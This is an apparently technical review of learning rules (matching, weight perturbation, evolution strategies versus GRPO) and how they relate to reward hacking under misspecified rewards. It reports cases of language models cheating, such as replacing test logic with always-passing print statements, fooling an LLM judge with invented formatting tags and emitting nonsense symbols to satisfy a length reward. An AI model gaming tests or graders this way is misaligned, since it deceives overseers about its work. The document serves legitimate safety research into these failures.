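Animals that choose repeatedly between two sources of reward often divide their choices in proportion to the total reward they get from each. If a quarter of their rewards come from the left, they go left about a quarter of the time. Psychologists call this operant matching. It equalises the average reward per choice when both options are in use, because an option that gave more reward per choice would have a larger share of the total reward than of the choices.

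In 2006 Loewenstein and his colleague Seung showed that learning driven by the covariance of reward and neural activity leads to matching. The argument is short. Let A be 1 when the learner picks option 1 and 0 when it picks option 2, let r₁ and r₂ be the average rewards per choice, and let N be the activity of a neuron that influences the choice. If that activity affects the reward R only through the choice, then

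Cov(R, N) = (r₁ − r₂) · Cov(A, N)

Learning settles when the average weight change is zero, which under a covariance rule means that Cov(R, N) is zero. As long as the learner still uses both options, Cov(A, N) is not zero, so r₁ must equal r₂.

The best biological test of this link used fruit flies. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) let single flies choose between two odours in a Y-shaped chamber and rewarded them by activating their sugar-sensing neurons with light. Each reward became available at random and stayed available until the fly collected it. The reward probabilities changed after every 80 choices. Across 18 flies, the share of choices for each odour closely followed its share of rewards but was slightly less extreme, a pattern known as undermatching.

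In a model of the fly's memory centre, the learning rule produced matching if it subtracted the expected reward, the expected odour input or both. Without any subtraction, the model's choices were split about equally between the two odours, regardless of how often each was rewarded. Rajagopalan and colleagues then bypassed the flies' estimate of expected reward by directly activating the dopamine neurons that signal reward, so that every reward produced the same signal however predictable it was. Matching became much weaker. In a simpler task, where one odour was always rewarded and the other never was, the preference for the rewarded odour levelled off at around 75 percent, as the model without subtraction had predicted. Without subtraction, the rule can make a fly more willing to accept the rewarded odour but can't make it less willing to accept the unrewarded one.

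This is fairly direct evidence that subtracting the expected reward produces matching, although the rule without subtraction fitted some flies better. Those flies tended to match less closely. The fly's rule also seems not to use the receiving neuron's activity, so it is not strictly a three-factor rule, but the covariance argument does not depend on that factor.

### An exploit that recharges

Matching can make a learner use an exploit more often than would maximize its proxy reward. This happens when using the exploit lowers the exploit's later value, as in CoastRunners, where the targets took time to reappear after the boat hit them.

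Suppose the intended action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.25, and its true reward is the same. The exploit has a true reward of zero. At the start of each trial, an empty exploit recharges with probability 0.1, and it then stays charged until the learner uses it and collects a proxy reward of 1. If the learner uses the exploit with probability p on every trial, the average proxy reward per use is

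c = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9p)

The exploit yields less proxy reward the more often the learner uses it. A matching learner settles where both actions yield the same reward, so c = 0.25 and p = 1/3. Its average proxy reward is then 0.25 per trial, the same as if it never used the exploit.

To find the best fixed probability, take the average proxy reward per trial, J = 0.25(1 − p) + pc, and differentiate it:

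dJ/dp = (c − 0.25) + p · dc/dp

The first part is the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards. The second part is negative, because each use of the exploit removes a charge that a later use could have collected. The two parts sum to zero at p = 1/9, or 11 percent, where the learner receives a reward of 0.278 per trial. At the matching point the first part is zero but the second is −0.19, so the learner would receive more reward by using the exploit less.

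The single unit's update leaves out the second part if it credits each reward only to the choice made on the same trial. The average weight change is then ηp(1 − p)(c − 0.25), which is zero at the matching point. A backpropagation learner that assigns credit the same way exploits just as often.

A trace that lasts for several trials restores part of the missing term. The table shows where the unit settles when trials are one second apart, the trace is unbiased and the learning rate is small.

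| Learner | Use of the exploit | Proxy reward per trial | True reward per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exploits | 0% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Best fixed probability | 11% | 0.278 | 0.222 |
| Trace with τ = 30 s | 13% | 0.277 | 0.218 |
| Trace with τ = 5 s | 18% | 0.273 | 0.204 |
| Trace with τ = 1 s | 28% | 0.260 | 0.180 |
| Credit for the current trial only | 33% | 0.250 | 0.167 |

According to the equations, the worst optimizer of the proxy reward exploits three times as often as the best one and does three times as much damage to the true reward. This goes against the idea that a weaker learner is safer, but no experiment has tested the prediction with a deliberately wrong reward.

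The proxy reward would also be a misleading warning sign. A matching learner that starts out using the exploit on 1 percent of trials earns a proxy reward of 0.257 per trial. As its use of the exploit grows, its true reward declines, but its proxy reward rises to 0.278 when use reaches 11 percent, then falls to 0.25 when use reaches 33 percent.

The result depends on only one action recharging. *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* notes that matching is the best random strategy when both options recharge, although a fixed sequence of choices does better still. If an option recharges and its payoff per use is c, one more use adds c² to the average reward, not c. When both options recharge, equal payoffs mean equal squares, so matching coincides with the best random strategy. Here the intended action doesn't recharge, so one more use adds its full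 0.25. At the optimum, c² = 0.25 and c = 0.5, so the exploit should earn twice as much per use as the intended action. A learner that can count could do better than any fixed probability by using the exploit on every ninth trial, which earns 0.290.

Matching does not limit an exploit whose reward never runs out. Rajagopalan and colleagues point out that if the chance of reward does not depend on earlier choices, a covariance rule leads the animal to always choose the better option. If the exploit were always rewarded with probability 0.5, the learner would therefore stop using the intended action altogether.

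Errors in the rule can increase exploitation further. Loewenstein showed that subtracting the average reward and activity imperfectly leads to undermatching, which pulls choices towards an even split. If the learner's choices in the example deviated from an even split only 90 percent as much as its income did, it would use the exploit on about 36 percent of trials and earn less proxy reward than if it never exploited. But undermatching would reduce the use of an exploit that provided most of the income.

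An experimenter could easily mistake these effects for a difference between local learning and backpropagation. A three-factor learner with a one-second trace would use the exploit on 28 percent of trials, while a backpropagation learner that credited each choice with all later rewards would use it on 11 percent. But the backpropagation learner would also settle at 28 percent if it discounted rewards by a factor of 0.37 per trial, matching the decay of the trace.

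## Weak learning and the fair comparison of learning rules

A three-factor learner may avoid an exploit only because it learns slowly. When every connection receives the same reward signal, a single trial provides little information about any one weight, so the learner usually needs many more trials than a backpropagation learner of the same size. If an experimenter trains both for the same time and only the backpropagation learner hacks the reward, the cause may be its faster learning.

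### Why a broadcast reward is noisy

The problem is easiest to see in weight perturbation. In a network with D weights, the random changes ξ alter the reward by roughly

R − b ≈ g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … + g_Dξ_D

where b is the reward without the perturbation and g_k is the slope of the reward with respect to weight k. To update weight i, the rule multiplies this whole sum by ξ_i/σ². The weight's own term then averages g_i, which is the correct slope. The other D − 1 terms average zero but vary from trial to trial. If all the slopes have the same size g, the standard deviation of the update is g√(D + 1). With 10,000 weights, the noise is about 100 times as large as the signal. The learner must average about 10,000 trials to make the two equal.

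Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated how much this slows learning in a network with N inputs, M outputs and no hidden layer. The task was to reproduce another network's responses to random inputs, and each rule used its best learning rate.

| Rule | Share of the error removed per example | Examples needed to remove 63% of the error when M = N = 100 |
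|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 1/N | 100 |
| Node perturbation | 1/(MN) | 10,000 |
| Weight perturbation | 1/(MN²) | 1,000,000 |

If all three rules use the same very small learning rate, however, their average errors fall at the same speed, although the perturbation rules stop at a small residual error. Werfel and colleagues also saw this in a network with a hidden layer, where the three learning curves matched at a learning rate of 0.0004. At 0.004, weight perturbation no longer reached a low error, and at 0.04, node perturbation failed as well. An experimenter can therefore make the rules look alike or very different by choosing the learning rate.

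These calculations assume a new random input on every trial and a task with a single step. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, analysed tasks that last for T steps. Node perturbation then needs fresh noise in every neuron at every step, while weight perturbation still needs only one random number per weight. Their main case was a linear network trained repeatedly on one input sequence that varied along N_eff independent dimensions. With M outputs, both rules removed about 1/(M · N_eff + 2) of the error per trial, or 1/502 for 10 outputs and 50 dimensions. The final error was proportional to N_eff for weight perturbation and to T for node perturbation, so with 50 dimensions and 100 steps, node perturbation finished with twice as much error.

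Weight perturbation loses this advantage when each trial covers only part of the task. If covering the whole task takes P trials, weight perturbation learns roughly P times more slowly than node perturbation.

Weight perturbation also changes weights that have no effect on the reward. In simulations by Züge and colleagues, these weights drifted at random without limit, whereas node perturbation did not change them. This suggests that a wrong reward could do damage under weight perturbation that backpropagation would avoid. Suppose a weight starts at a good value and affects only something that the proxy reward leaves out. The gradient of the proxy reward with respect to that weight is zero, so backpropagation would not move it, but weight perturbation would let it drift, and the true reward could fall. No experiment has tested this prediction, and the result would not be reward hacking, because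 the drift does not raise the proxy reward.

Noise in the reward adds further error. *The Cost of Mismatch* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies weight perturbation in language models, where the learner compares a perturbed model with the original and each generates its own answers. A smaller perturbation, μ, reduces the real difference in reward but not the chance variation between answers. The rule divides by μ, so it magnifies that variation. For d weights and a reward variance of σ², the expected squared error from this source can be as large as 2dσ²/μ². With a million weights and μ = 0.001, that is 2 × 10¹² times σ². Scoring both models on the same fixed answers removes the growth with 1/μ², but it also changes what the learner optimizes.

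An exploit that needs precise weights should be especially hard to find with weight perturbation, because large perturbations average out its reward and small ones change the reward too little to detect easily.

### Slow learners that catch up

More training can close most of the accuracy gap between weight perturbation and gradient descent. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Züge and colleagues reached 92.3 percent accuracy with weight perturbation and 97.7 percent with ordinary gradient descent after 50,000 updates. In *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, Inoue (2026) used larger batches of images and trained for up to 450,000 updates. Weight perturbation reached about 97 percent, while backpropagation peaked early at 97.5 to 98 percent.

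Training took 450,000 updates with batches of 4,000 images, or 30,000 passes through the data. After only ten passes, weight perturbation had reached 90.2 percent and backpropagation 97.4 percent. Weight perturbation did worse in networks with five hidden layers, reaching 73.1 percent after ten passes, and Inoue did not bring these networks up to the level of backpropagation. Backpropagation also declined to roughly 94 percent during the long run, so the ranking of the two rules depended on when training stopped.

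Better feedback can also help. Lansdell, Prakash and Kording (2019), in *Learning to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem*, used node perturbation to train feedback weights that supplied error signals to the hidden neurons. When classifying small photographs into ten classes, the network reached 74.8 percent accuracy, compared with 76.9 percent for backpropagation and 72.4 percent for fixed random feedback.

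All of these networks learned from correct labels, so they are evidence about reward hacking only by analogy. But they give a reason to doubt that a slow learner is safe, since the same extra training that improves its accuracy could also lead it to an exploit.

### A delay that looks like safety

The example with two actions (a proxy reward of 1.0 for the exploit and 0.6 for the intended action) shows how misleading a short test can be. Suppose the learner initially chooses the exploit once in 1,000 choices, so p = 0.001. The weight grows on average by 0.4ηp(1 − p) per choice, where η is the learning rate. Adding up the time for each small increase until p reaches 0.5 gives

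number of updates = (2L + e^L − e^(−L)) / (0.4η), with L = ln(999) ≈ 6.91

or about 2,530/η. Nearly 90 percent of that time passes before p reaches even 1 percent, because the learner rarely tries the exploit and so rarely has a chance to reinforce it.

A rule that keeps only half of the average gradient needs about 5,060/η updates. If η = 0.1 and the experimenter stops after 30,000 updates, the two learners look completely different:

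| Learner | Updates until p = 0.5 | p after 30,000 updates | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 25,300 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.003 |
| Half gradient | 50,600 | 0.0025 | 0.601 | 0.599 |

A backpropagation learner with half the learning rate would produce exactly the same row as the second rule, and both learners end up with the exploit if training continues, so the result doesn't show that the second rule resists reward hacking. A factor of two is small compared with the slowdowns above. If the local rule learned 100 times more slowly, as node perturbation does in the calculation with 100 outputs, the exploit would take about 2.5 million updates to reach p = 0.5.

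These figures are based on the average update, but individual runs vary. If the baseline stays at 0.6, the weight changes only when the learner tries the exploit. The time to reach p = 0.5 then has a standard deviation of about 3,600 updates, and roughly one full-gradient learner in eight would still be below 0.5 after 30,000 updates. An experimenter who trained each learner only once could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

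### Sudden onsets as learners become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt showed that real tasks can have similar thresholds. They wrote nine wrong rewards for simulations of road traffic, COVID policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. In five of the nine cases, more capable learners earned less true reward, and in four of those the fall was sudden.

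In one traffic task, the goal was to keep commutes short, but the proxy reward measured average speed. Small networks that controlled a car on an entry ramp learned to merge onto the highway. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so it never slowed the many cars already on the highway. Average speed went up, but the people in the stopped car could not complete their commute. The researchers' safe reference network for this task had only four hidden units.

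Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In the traffic simulation, more precise actions lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same, so learners with similar proxy rewards can do different amounts of harm. Every learner used backpropagation, so these results apply to local rules only by analogy. A local rule that makes a large network perform like a small one could keep it below the threshold for reward hacking, but only until better training or a larger network pushed it over.

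Later work found that reward hacking can start late in a single training run. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), language models learning to write code tried and failed to cheat on the tests for about ten training steps. They then solved the tasks properly until about step 25, when they began to cheat successfully by replacing the test logic with print statements that always passed. This pattern appeared in all five runs of both models. If training had stopped at step 20, the models would have seemed to have given up cheating. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), sustained hacking began around step 164, although reasoning about the exploit was detectable by about step 103.

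*SimHack* (2026) defines the onset as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled attempts are hacks, or p = 0.5 in the example. Runs with the same settings can have different onsets. Models that hack more at the start do not always reach the threshold sooner, because other parts of the training setup also affect the onset.

More recent evidence also complicates the idea that capability makes hacking worse. *SpecBench* (2026) scores coding agents on visible tests, which they can optimize for, and on hidden tests of the same software. Strong and weak models both did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on the hidden ones. Even the best model had a gap between the two scores. Greater capability can therefore make more exploits available while also making it easier to earn the proxy reward by doing the task properly. An agent trained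 with a local rule that learned poorly might lack both abilities.

### Over-optimized reward models

The size of the gap between proxy and true reward also depends on how strongly a learner optimizes the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with reward models, networks that learn from preferences to score a language model's answers. They replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, so its scores defined the true reward. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its preferences and supplied the proxy reward.

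They then optimized a language model against the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing any weights. Under both methods, the true reward rose at first and later fell. It fitted these curves:

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

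Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constants α and β differ between methods. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so over-optimizing against them did less damage.

Reinforcement learning had to move the policy much further than best-of-n to get the same improvement, and over-optimization set in later. A comparison at equal d would make reinforcement learning look safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between the rewards and reached a higher peak in true reward. Neither method is a three-factor rule, but the experiment shows that an apparent difference between optimizers can shrink when they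 are compared at the same proxy reward.

Over-optimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also accounted for the amount of preference data. In their model, the best possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence the designer allows. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, the dependence on M closely matched the prediction. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40 percent. The upper limit applies to any policy that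 learns about the true reward only through those comparisons, so under the model's assumptions no learning rule can make up for information the proxy lacks.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using text versions of small grid worlds. Training raised the observed reward but did not improve hidden safety performance, and sometimes made it worse. The study suggests better exploration and credit assignment may not be enough to fix this.

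### What a fair test needs

An experimenter should compare the true reward of two learners at equal proxy reward, not at equal training time. In practice, this means recording both rewards throughout training and plotting one against the other. The two learners in the example then follow the same line,

true reward = 1.5 × (1.0 − proxy reward)

and the apparent safety of the slower one disappears.

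But with only two actions, every learning rule must follow that line, so the test could never show a difference. Adding a useless action that earns zero on both rewards makes a difference possible. A learner can then earn an average proxy reward of 0.6 by always choosing the intended action, which gives a true reward of 0.6. It can also earn 0.6 by choosing the exploit 60 percent of the time and the useless action otherwise, which gives a true reward of 0. If two rules reach the same proxy reward in such different ways, slow learning alone is a poor explanation for the difference in true reward.

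The experimenter should also compare learning rules over the whole course of training, because the proxy reward can rise and then fall. With the recharging exploit, for example, the matching learner ended with the same proxy reward as a learner that never exploits, but a third less true reward.

A convincing test would also need the following:

- A deliberately wrong reward, and a true reward that the experimenter can measure.
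- A control in which both rules train on the true reward. If the local learner fails there as well, its failure to hack shows little. The experimenter can also use this control to choose each rule's learning rate, which avoids selecting for or against hacking.
- Several runs of each learner with different random seeds, since the onset varies by chance.
- A long run, because a flat proxy reward does not show that learning has finished. The half-gradient learner's proxy reward had risen by less than 0.001 after 30,000 updates. Starting the exploit at 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent would shorten the wait from 2,530/η to about 270/η updates.

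Some local learners may never reach as high a proxy reward as backpropagation learners. The experimenter can then compare them with backpropagation learners from earlier in training, but won't learn from this comparison what the local rule would do at higher proxy rewards.

No published experiment had met all these conditions by December 2026. Several meet some of them:

| Study | What it compared | Main missing element |
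|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Learners of different capability under nine wrong rewards | A local learning rule |
| Gao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning and best-of-n at equal proxy reward | A local learning rule |
| *From Rebound to Remedy* | Training with hacking and a baseline without it, over five seeds | A local learning rule |
| Inoue | Weight perturbation and backpropagation over a long run | A wrong reward |
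| Atwi and colleagues | R-STDP, e-prop and BPTT in the same network | A wrong reward |

The traffic simulation would be a good place to start, because it already has a wrong reward, a measurable true reward and a known exploit. Local rules should be able to train its smallest networks, but the exploit appeared only in larger ones, so the control with the correct reward would be essential.

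## Reward hacking in language models trained by random weight changes

The closest large-scale evidence comes from language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for the length of its answers. The model sometimes hacked the reward when they trained it by backpropagation, but never when they used random weight changes. This is direct evidence about random weight changes under a wrong reward, but it applies to three-factor rules only by analogy. The two training methods also differed in more than how they assign credit.

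### How evolution strategies work

Evolution strategies (ES) apply weight perturbation to a population of networks. Qiu and colleagues start with a trained language model and repeat four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add random noise σε to every weight. The number ε has mean 0 and variance 1, and differs between weights and between copies.
2. Let each copy answer the training prompts, and score the answers to get a reward R.
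3. Subtract the average reward of all the copies from each R, and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result Z.
4. Change each weight of the original model by α times the average of Z · ε over the copies, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose four copies receive rewards of −20, −60, −40 and −80, so their Z values are about 1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and −1.34. If the values of ε for one weight are 1.2, −0.5, 0.3 and −1.0, the average of Z · ε is about 0.83. The weight tended to be higher in the copies with higher rewards, so the update raises it. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies and a σ of about 0.001.

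In ES, as in a three-factor rule with a broadcast reward, a single number, Z, multiplies a separate quantity at each weight, and no error signal passes backwards through the network. Step 3 subtracts the average reward, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect, and ES avoids the problem R-STDP has with offsets.

But ε is random noise, whereas an eligibility trace records the activity of the neurons on both sides of a connection. ES also does not learn online, because all 30 copies must start from the same weights and finish their answers before ES updates those weights. An animal or a working robot has only one network to try out.

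Thirty copies are enough for billions of weights, which is surprising because the noise in weight perturbation grows with the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues suspect that only a few directions in weight space matter when fine-tuning an already capable model. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that larger models need fewer copies. After 300 updates on school maths problems, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the reward by 0.035 in a model with half a billion weights, but by only 0.003 in one with three billion.

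The backpropagation method in the comparison was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It uses a single model to generate a group of answers to each prompt, choosing each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to the model's probabilities. Like ES, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then uses backpropagation to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely. Both methods learn from one number per answer, but ES randomizes the weights instead of the choice of tokens.

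Qiu and colleagues tested ES with a correct reward on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. ES brought a model with seven billion weights to 66.8 percent accuracy, compared with 57.5 percent for the best of five reinforcement-learning baselines, so ES was not simply a weaker learner in this setting.

### A reward for short answers

For the test of reward hacking, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the reward

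R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

measured in characters. The content of the answer did not count. There were only two training prompts, one of which was "Solve: 3 + 5 =". Its shortest correct answer is "8", but "7" or a stray symbol would earn the same maximum reward of 0.

They tested the models on eight other easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, and sampled 20 answers to each. They rescaled the reward so that 1 meant exactly the right length and 0 meant 2,000 characters away from it. They also measured the KL divergence from the original model, as a sign of how much of the original behaviour remained.

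GRPO can include a KL divergence penalty of strength β. Qiu and colleagues tried β = 0 and ten values from 0.01 to 1, with four runs of 1,000 iterations at each setting. With β at 0 or 0.01, models trained with GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by giving short answers made of nonsensical symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. Models trained with ES had no penalty and did not hack the reward in any of four runs at each of three noise levels.

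The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85, with standard deviations across runs.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
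| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

ES with the larger noise earned the highest reward, and its divergence was about half that of the GRPO setting with the closest reward. Its results also varied much less between runs.

However, Qiu and colleagues left the hacked runs out of these averages, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO models that did not hack. The table doesn't list the number of hacked runs or their rewards. Leaving these runs out may explain why GRPO with no penalty appears to have diverged less than GRPO with a penalty, if the hacked models had moved furthest. The runs also vary enough that chance could explain the difference.

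The missing rewards matter because a fair test compares learners at equal proxy reward. On a scale of 2,000 characters, ES's score of 0.919 means that its answers missed the target length by 162 characters on average, although the targets were only one to five characters long. A model that answered every test question with a single symbol would score 0.999. ES therefore stopped well short of the maximum proxy reward, and the hacked GRPO models may have come closer to it.

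Qiu and colleagues used KL divergence rather than accuracy to measure behaviour in this experiment. They describe KL divergence as strongly correlated with question-answering performance. A short, fluent but wrong answer would also be reward hacking, and it would be harder to notice than a string of symbols.

The small number of runs also limits the conclusion. If ES led to reward hacking in one run out of five on average, 12 runs would still show no hacking about 7 percent of the time.

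### Why exploits might not survive the noise

Qiu and colleagues suggest that exploits are narrow peaks in the reward, which random weight changes tend to miss. Weight perturbation smooths the reward, so it favours behaviour that still earns a high reward when the weights are noisy. This effect becomes stronger as more weights have to be precise. Suppose an exploit works only if each of ten weights stays within one standard deviation of its ideal value. Each weight does so in about 68 percent of the noisy copies of the model, but all ten do in only about 2 percent. Intended behaviour that tolerates the noise would earn a much higher average reward across the copies, even if it earned less without noise.

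Ba and colleagues also report that ES may overfit the rewards it observes and get stuck near a local optimum if the noise size σ is too small, and that training can become unstable and performance can collapse if σ is too large. Any protection against exploits should therefore depend on σ.

The conciseness experiment did not measure whether the nonsense answers came from a narrow peak, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation still needs direct evidence. One test would be to add ES-sized noise to the weights of a hacked GRPO model and a model that answers properly, then check whether the hacked model loses more reward.

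### Sharp optima and inaccurate rewards

Other experiments support a link between sharp peaks and reward hacking. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a proxy reward tends to be less accurate where it changes abruptly. They measure inaccuracy by the Bradley–Terry loss, which is high when the proxy poorly predicts which of two answers is preferable.

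Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between answers. Two answers no more than δ apart can then differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If their proxy rewards differ by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. Ackermann and colleagues prove that such pairs raise the loss by at least

2[s(K) − s(Lδ)]² · P

where s is the sigmoid function and P is the probability that two answers from the policy form such a pair. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, for example, the loss is at least 0.013 higher than it would be under the true reward.

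Under their assumptions, the policy rarely produces such pairs if the optimum is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely lower the proxy reward. Training can favour flat optima through gradient regularization, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective.

The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a smooth proxy reward. Language models choose from discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two answers. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so the true reward may also change abruptly. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge these problems and rely on experiments to show the idea works for language models.

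In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained a model to summarise online posts, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. They measured sharpness much as ES explores, by trying 32 perturbations of the weights and recording the largest fall in proxy reward. Within each stage of training, the gradient grew and then shrank. As it shrank, the sharpness and the proxy's errors fell too.

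The clearest case of reward hacking involved school maths problems, with a second language model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without any regularization, models learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. These are the true accuracies of a model with 1.5 billion weights:

| Training | Accuracy |
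|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Judge's reward, no regularization | 1.9% |
| Judge's reward with a KL penalty | 55.5% |
| Judge's reward with gradient regularization | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization also helped when the reward came from preferences between answers. A model with three billion weights beat reference answers 59.2 percent of the time with gradient regularization, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty, and 44.2 percent with neither. When a rule-based reward covered both correct answers and correct formatting, gradient regularization made a small model more accurate but slightly worse at following the format. Without it, the model focused too much on the format, which was easier to learn.

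These results support the idea that sharp optima and reward hacking often occur together. But Ackermann and colleagues trained every model by backpropagation. If flatness prevents the exploit, designers can get flatness without changing the learning rule, and any test of ES should include a backpropagation learner with gradient regularization as a control. In the conciseness experiment, even a small KL penalty stopped GRPO from hacking the reward.

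The theory covers proxy rewards that are wrong because they are too sharp, but Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover those that are wrong over a wide, flat region. In such a region, favouring flatness could even cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this in their experiments.

If a reward model prefers long answers, the exploit is wide because a great many combinations of weights will produce long answers. ES should find that exploit as readily as GRPO does. The evolved circuit that picked up radio signals is an older example of random variation and selection exploiting a flaw.

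The smoothing argument also applies less directly to three-factor rules. In R-max and node perturbation, the noise is in neurons' activity, so these rules favour behaviour that tolerates noisy activity, not noisy weights. An exploit could tolerate one kind of noise but not the other. A rule that relies on random transmitter release at single synapses is closer to ES, but the release varies from spike to spike, whereas an ES copy keeps the same altered weights for its whole answer. Neither team tested any of these rules, so we can only predict whether they would avoid the same exploits as ES.

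### Differences in exploration

ES may have avoided the nonsense answers because it never found them. During training, each perturbed copy used greedy decoding, always choosing its most probable next token, whereas GRPO sampled tokens according to their probabilities. If a useless symbol initially had a probability of 0.1 percent, and GRPO sampled 30 answers to a prompt at each step, the symbol would appear about once every 33 steps, and GRPO could then reinforce it. Under ES, the symbol would appear only if the weight noise made it the most probable token in some copy.

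Qiu and colleagues list this as a second reason for the result, since random choices at every token give GRPO more chances to find a hack. This is a difference in exploration, not credit assignment. To separate it from smoothing, an experimenter could start ES from a model that has already learned to hack the reward under GRPO. The model should stop using the exploit if weight noise removes the exploit's reward advantage, and keep using it if ES had only failed to find it.

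ES may also optimize the reward less completely. Ba and colleagues trained models on maths problems with about the same amount of computation for each method. With one attempt per question, the average accuracy of a Llama model with three billion weights over six tasks rose from 44.1 to 47.1 percent under GRPO and to 45.9 percent under ES. With 32 attempts and only one correct answer needed, its success rate fell from 78.6 to 77.0 percent under GRPO but rose to 80.4 percent under ES.

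GRPO thus tended to concentrate on fewer kinds of answer than ES. That concentration makes a single attempt more reliable when the reward is correct, but it could let an exploit replace more of the model's behaviour when the reward is wrong. This prediction does not depend on whether the exploit is a narrow peak.

The quality of the GRPO baseline matters as well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES method but got different results on Countdown:

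| Model | Study | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The figures from Qiu and colleagues are for the better of their standard GRPO versions. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the disagreement. If such details can reverse the ranking on a correct reward, they could also affect how often GRPO hacks a misspecified one. The later studies of ES by Abdi, Ba and their colleagues used correct rewards on reasoning tasks, so they retest its accuracy but not its resistance to reward hacking.

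### Weight drift and forgetting

ES changes a model's weights far more than GRPO does, even when the two reach similar accuracy. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain this as a random walk. Most directions in weight space have little effect on the reward, so nothing consistently pulls the weights back when noise pushes them along those directions. Over T updates of a model with d weights, the expected distance is about

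√(α²dT/N)

Hoy and colleagues used a model with about four billion weights, 30 copies and α = 0.00075. The formula gives distances of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. Nearly all of the movement was therefore what random noise would produce without any reward. The corresponding GRPO distances were 1.00 and 1.84.

Züge and colleagues saw the same kind of drift in small networks trained by weight perturbation. In a language model, any damage from this drift would be a loss of abilities that the training did not reward. The 2026 studies differ on how serious that loss is.

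| Study | Weight change under ES compared with GRPO | Abilities outside the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | About 1,000 times | Everyday reasoning fell by about 10% from its best under ES, but stayed stable under GRPO |
| Hoy and colleagues | 87 to 107 times | General knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO |
| Ba and colleagues | 41 to 44 times | Success within 32 attempts rose on average under ES and fell under GRPO, in three models |

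The published abstract of *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting* (Abdi et al., 2026) describes the weight change under ES only as larger, while the earlier abstract described it as "orders of magnitude larger".

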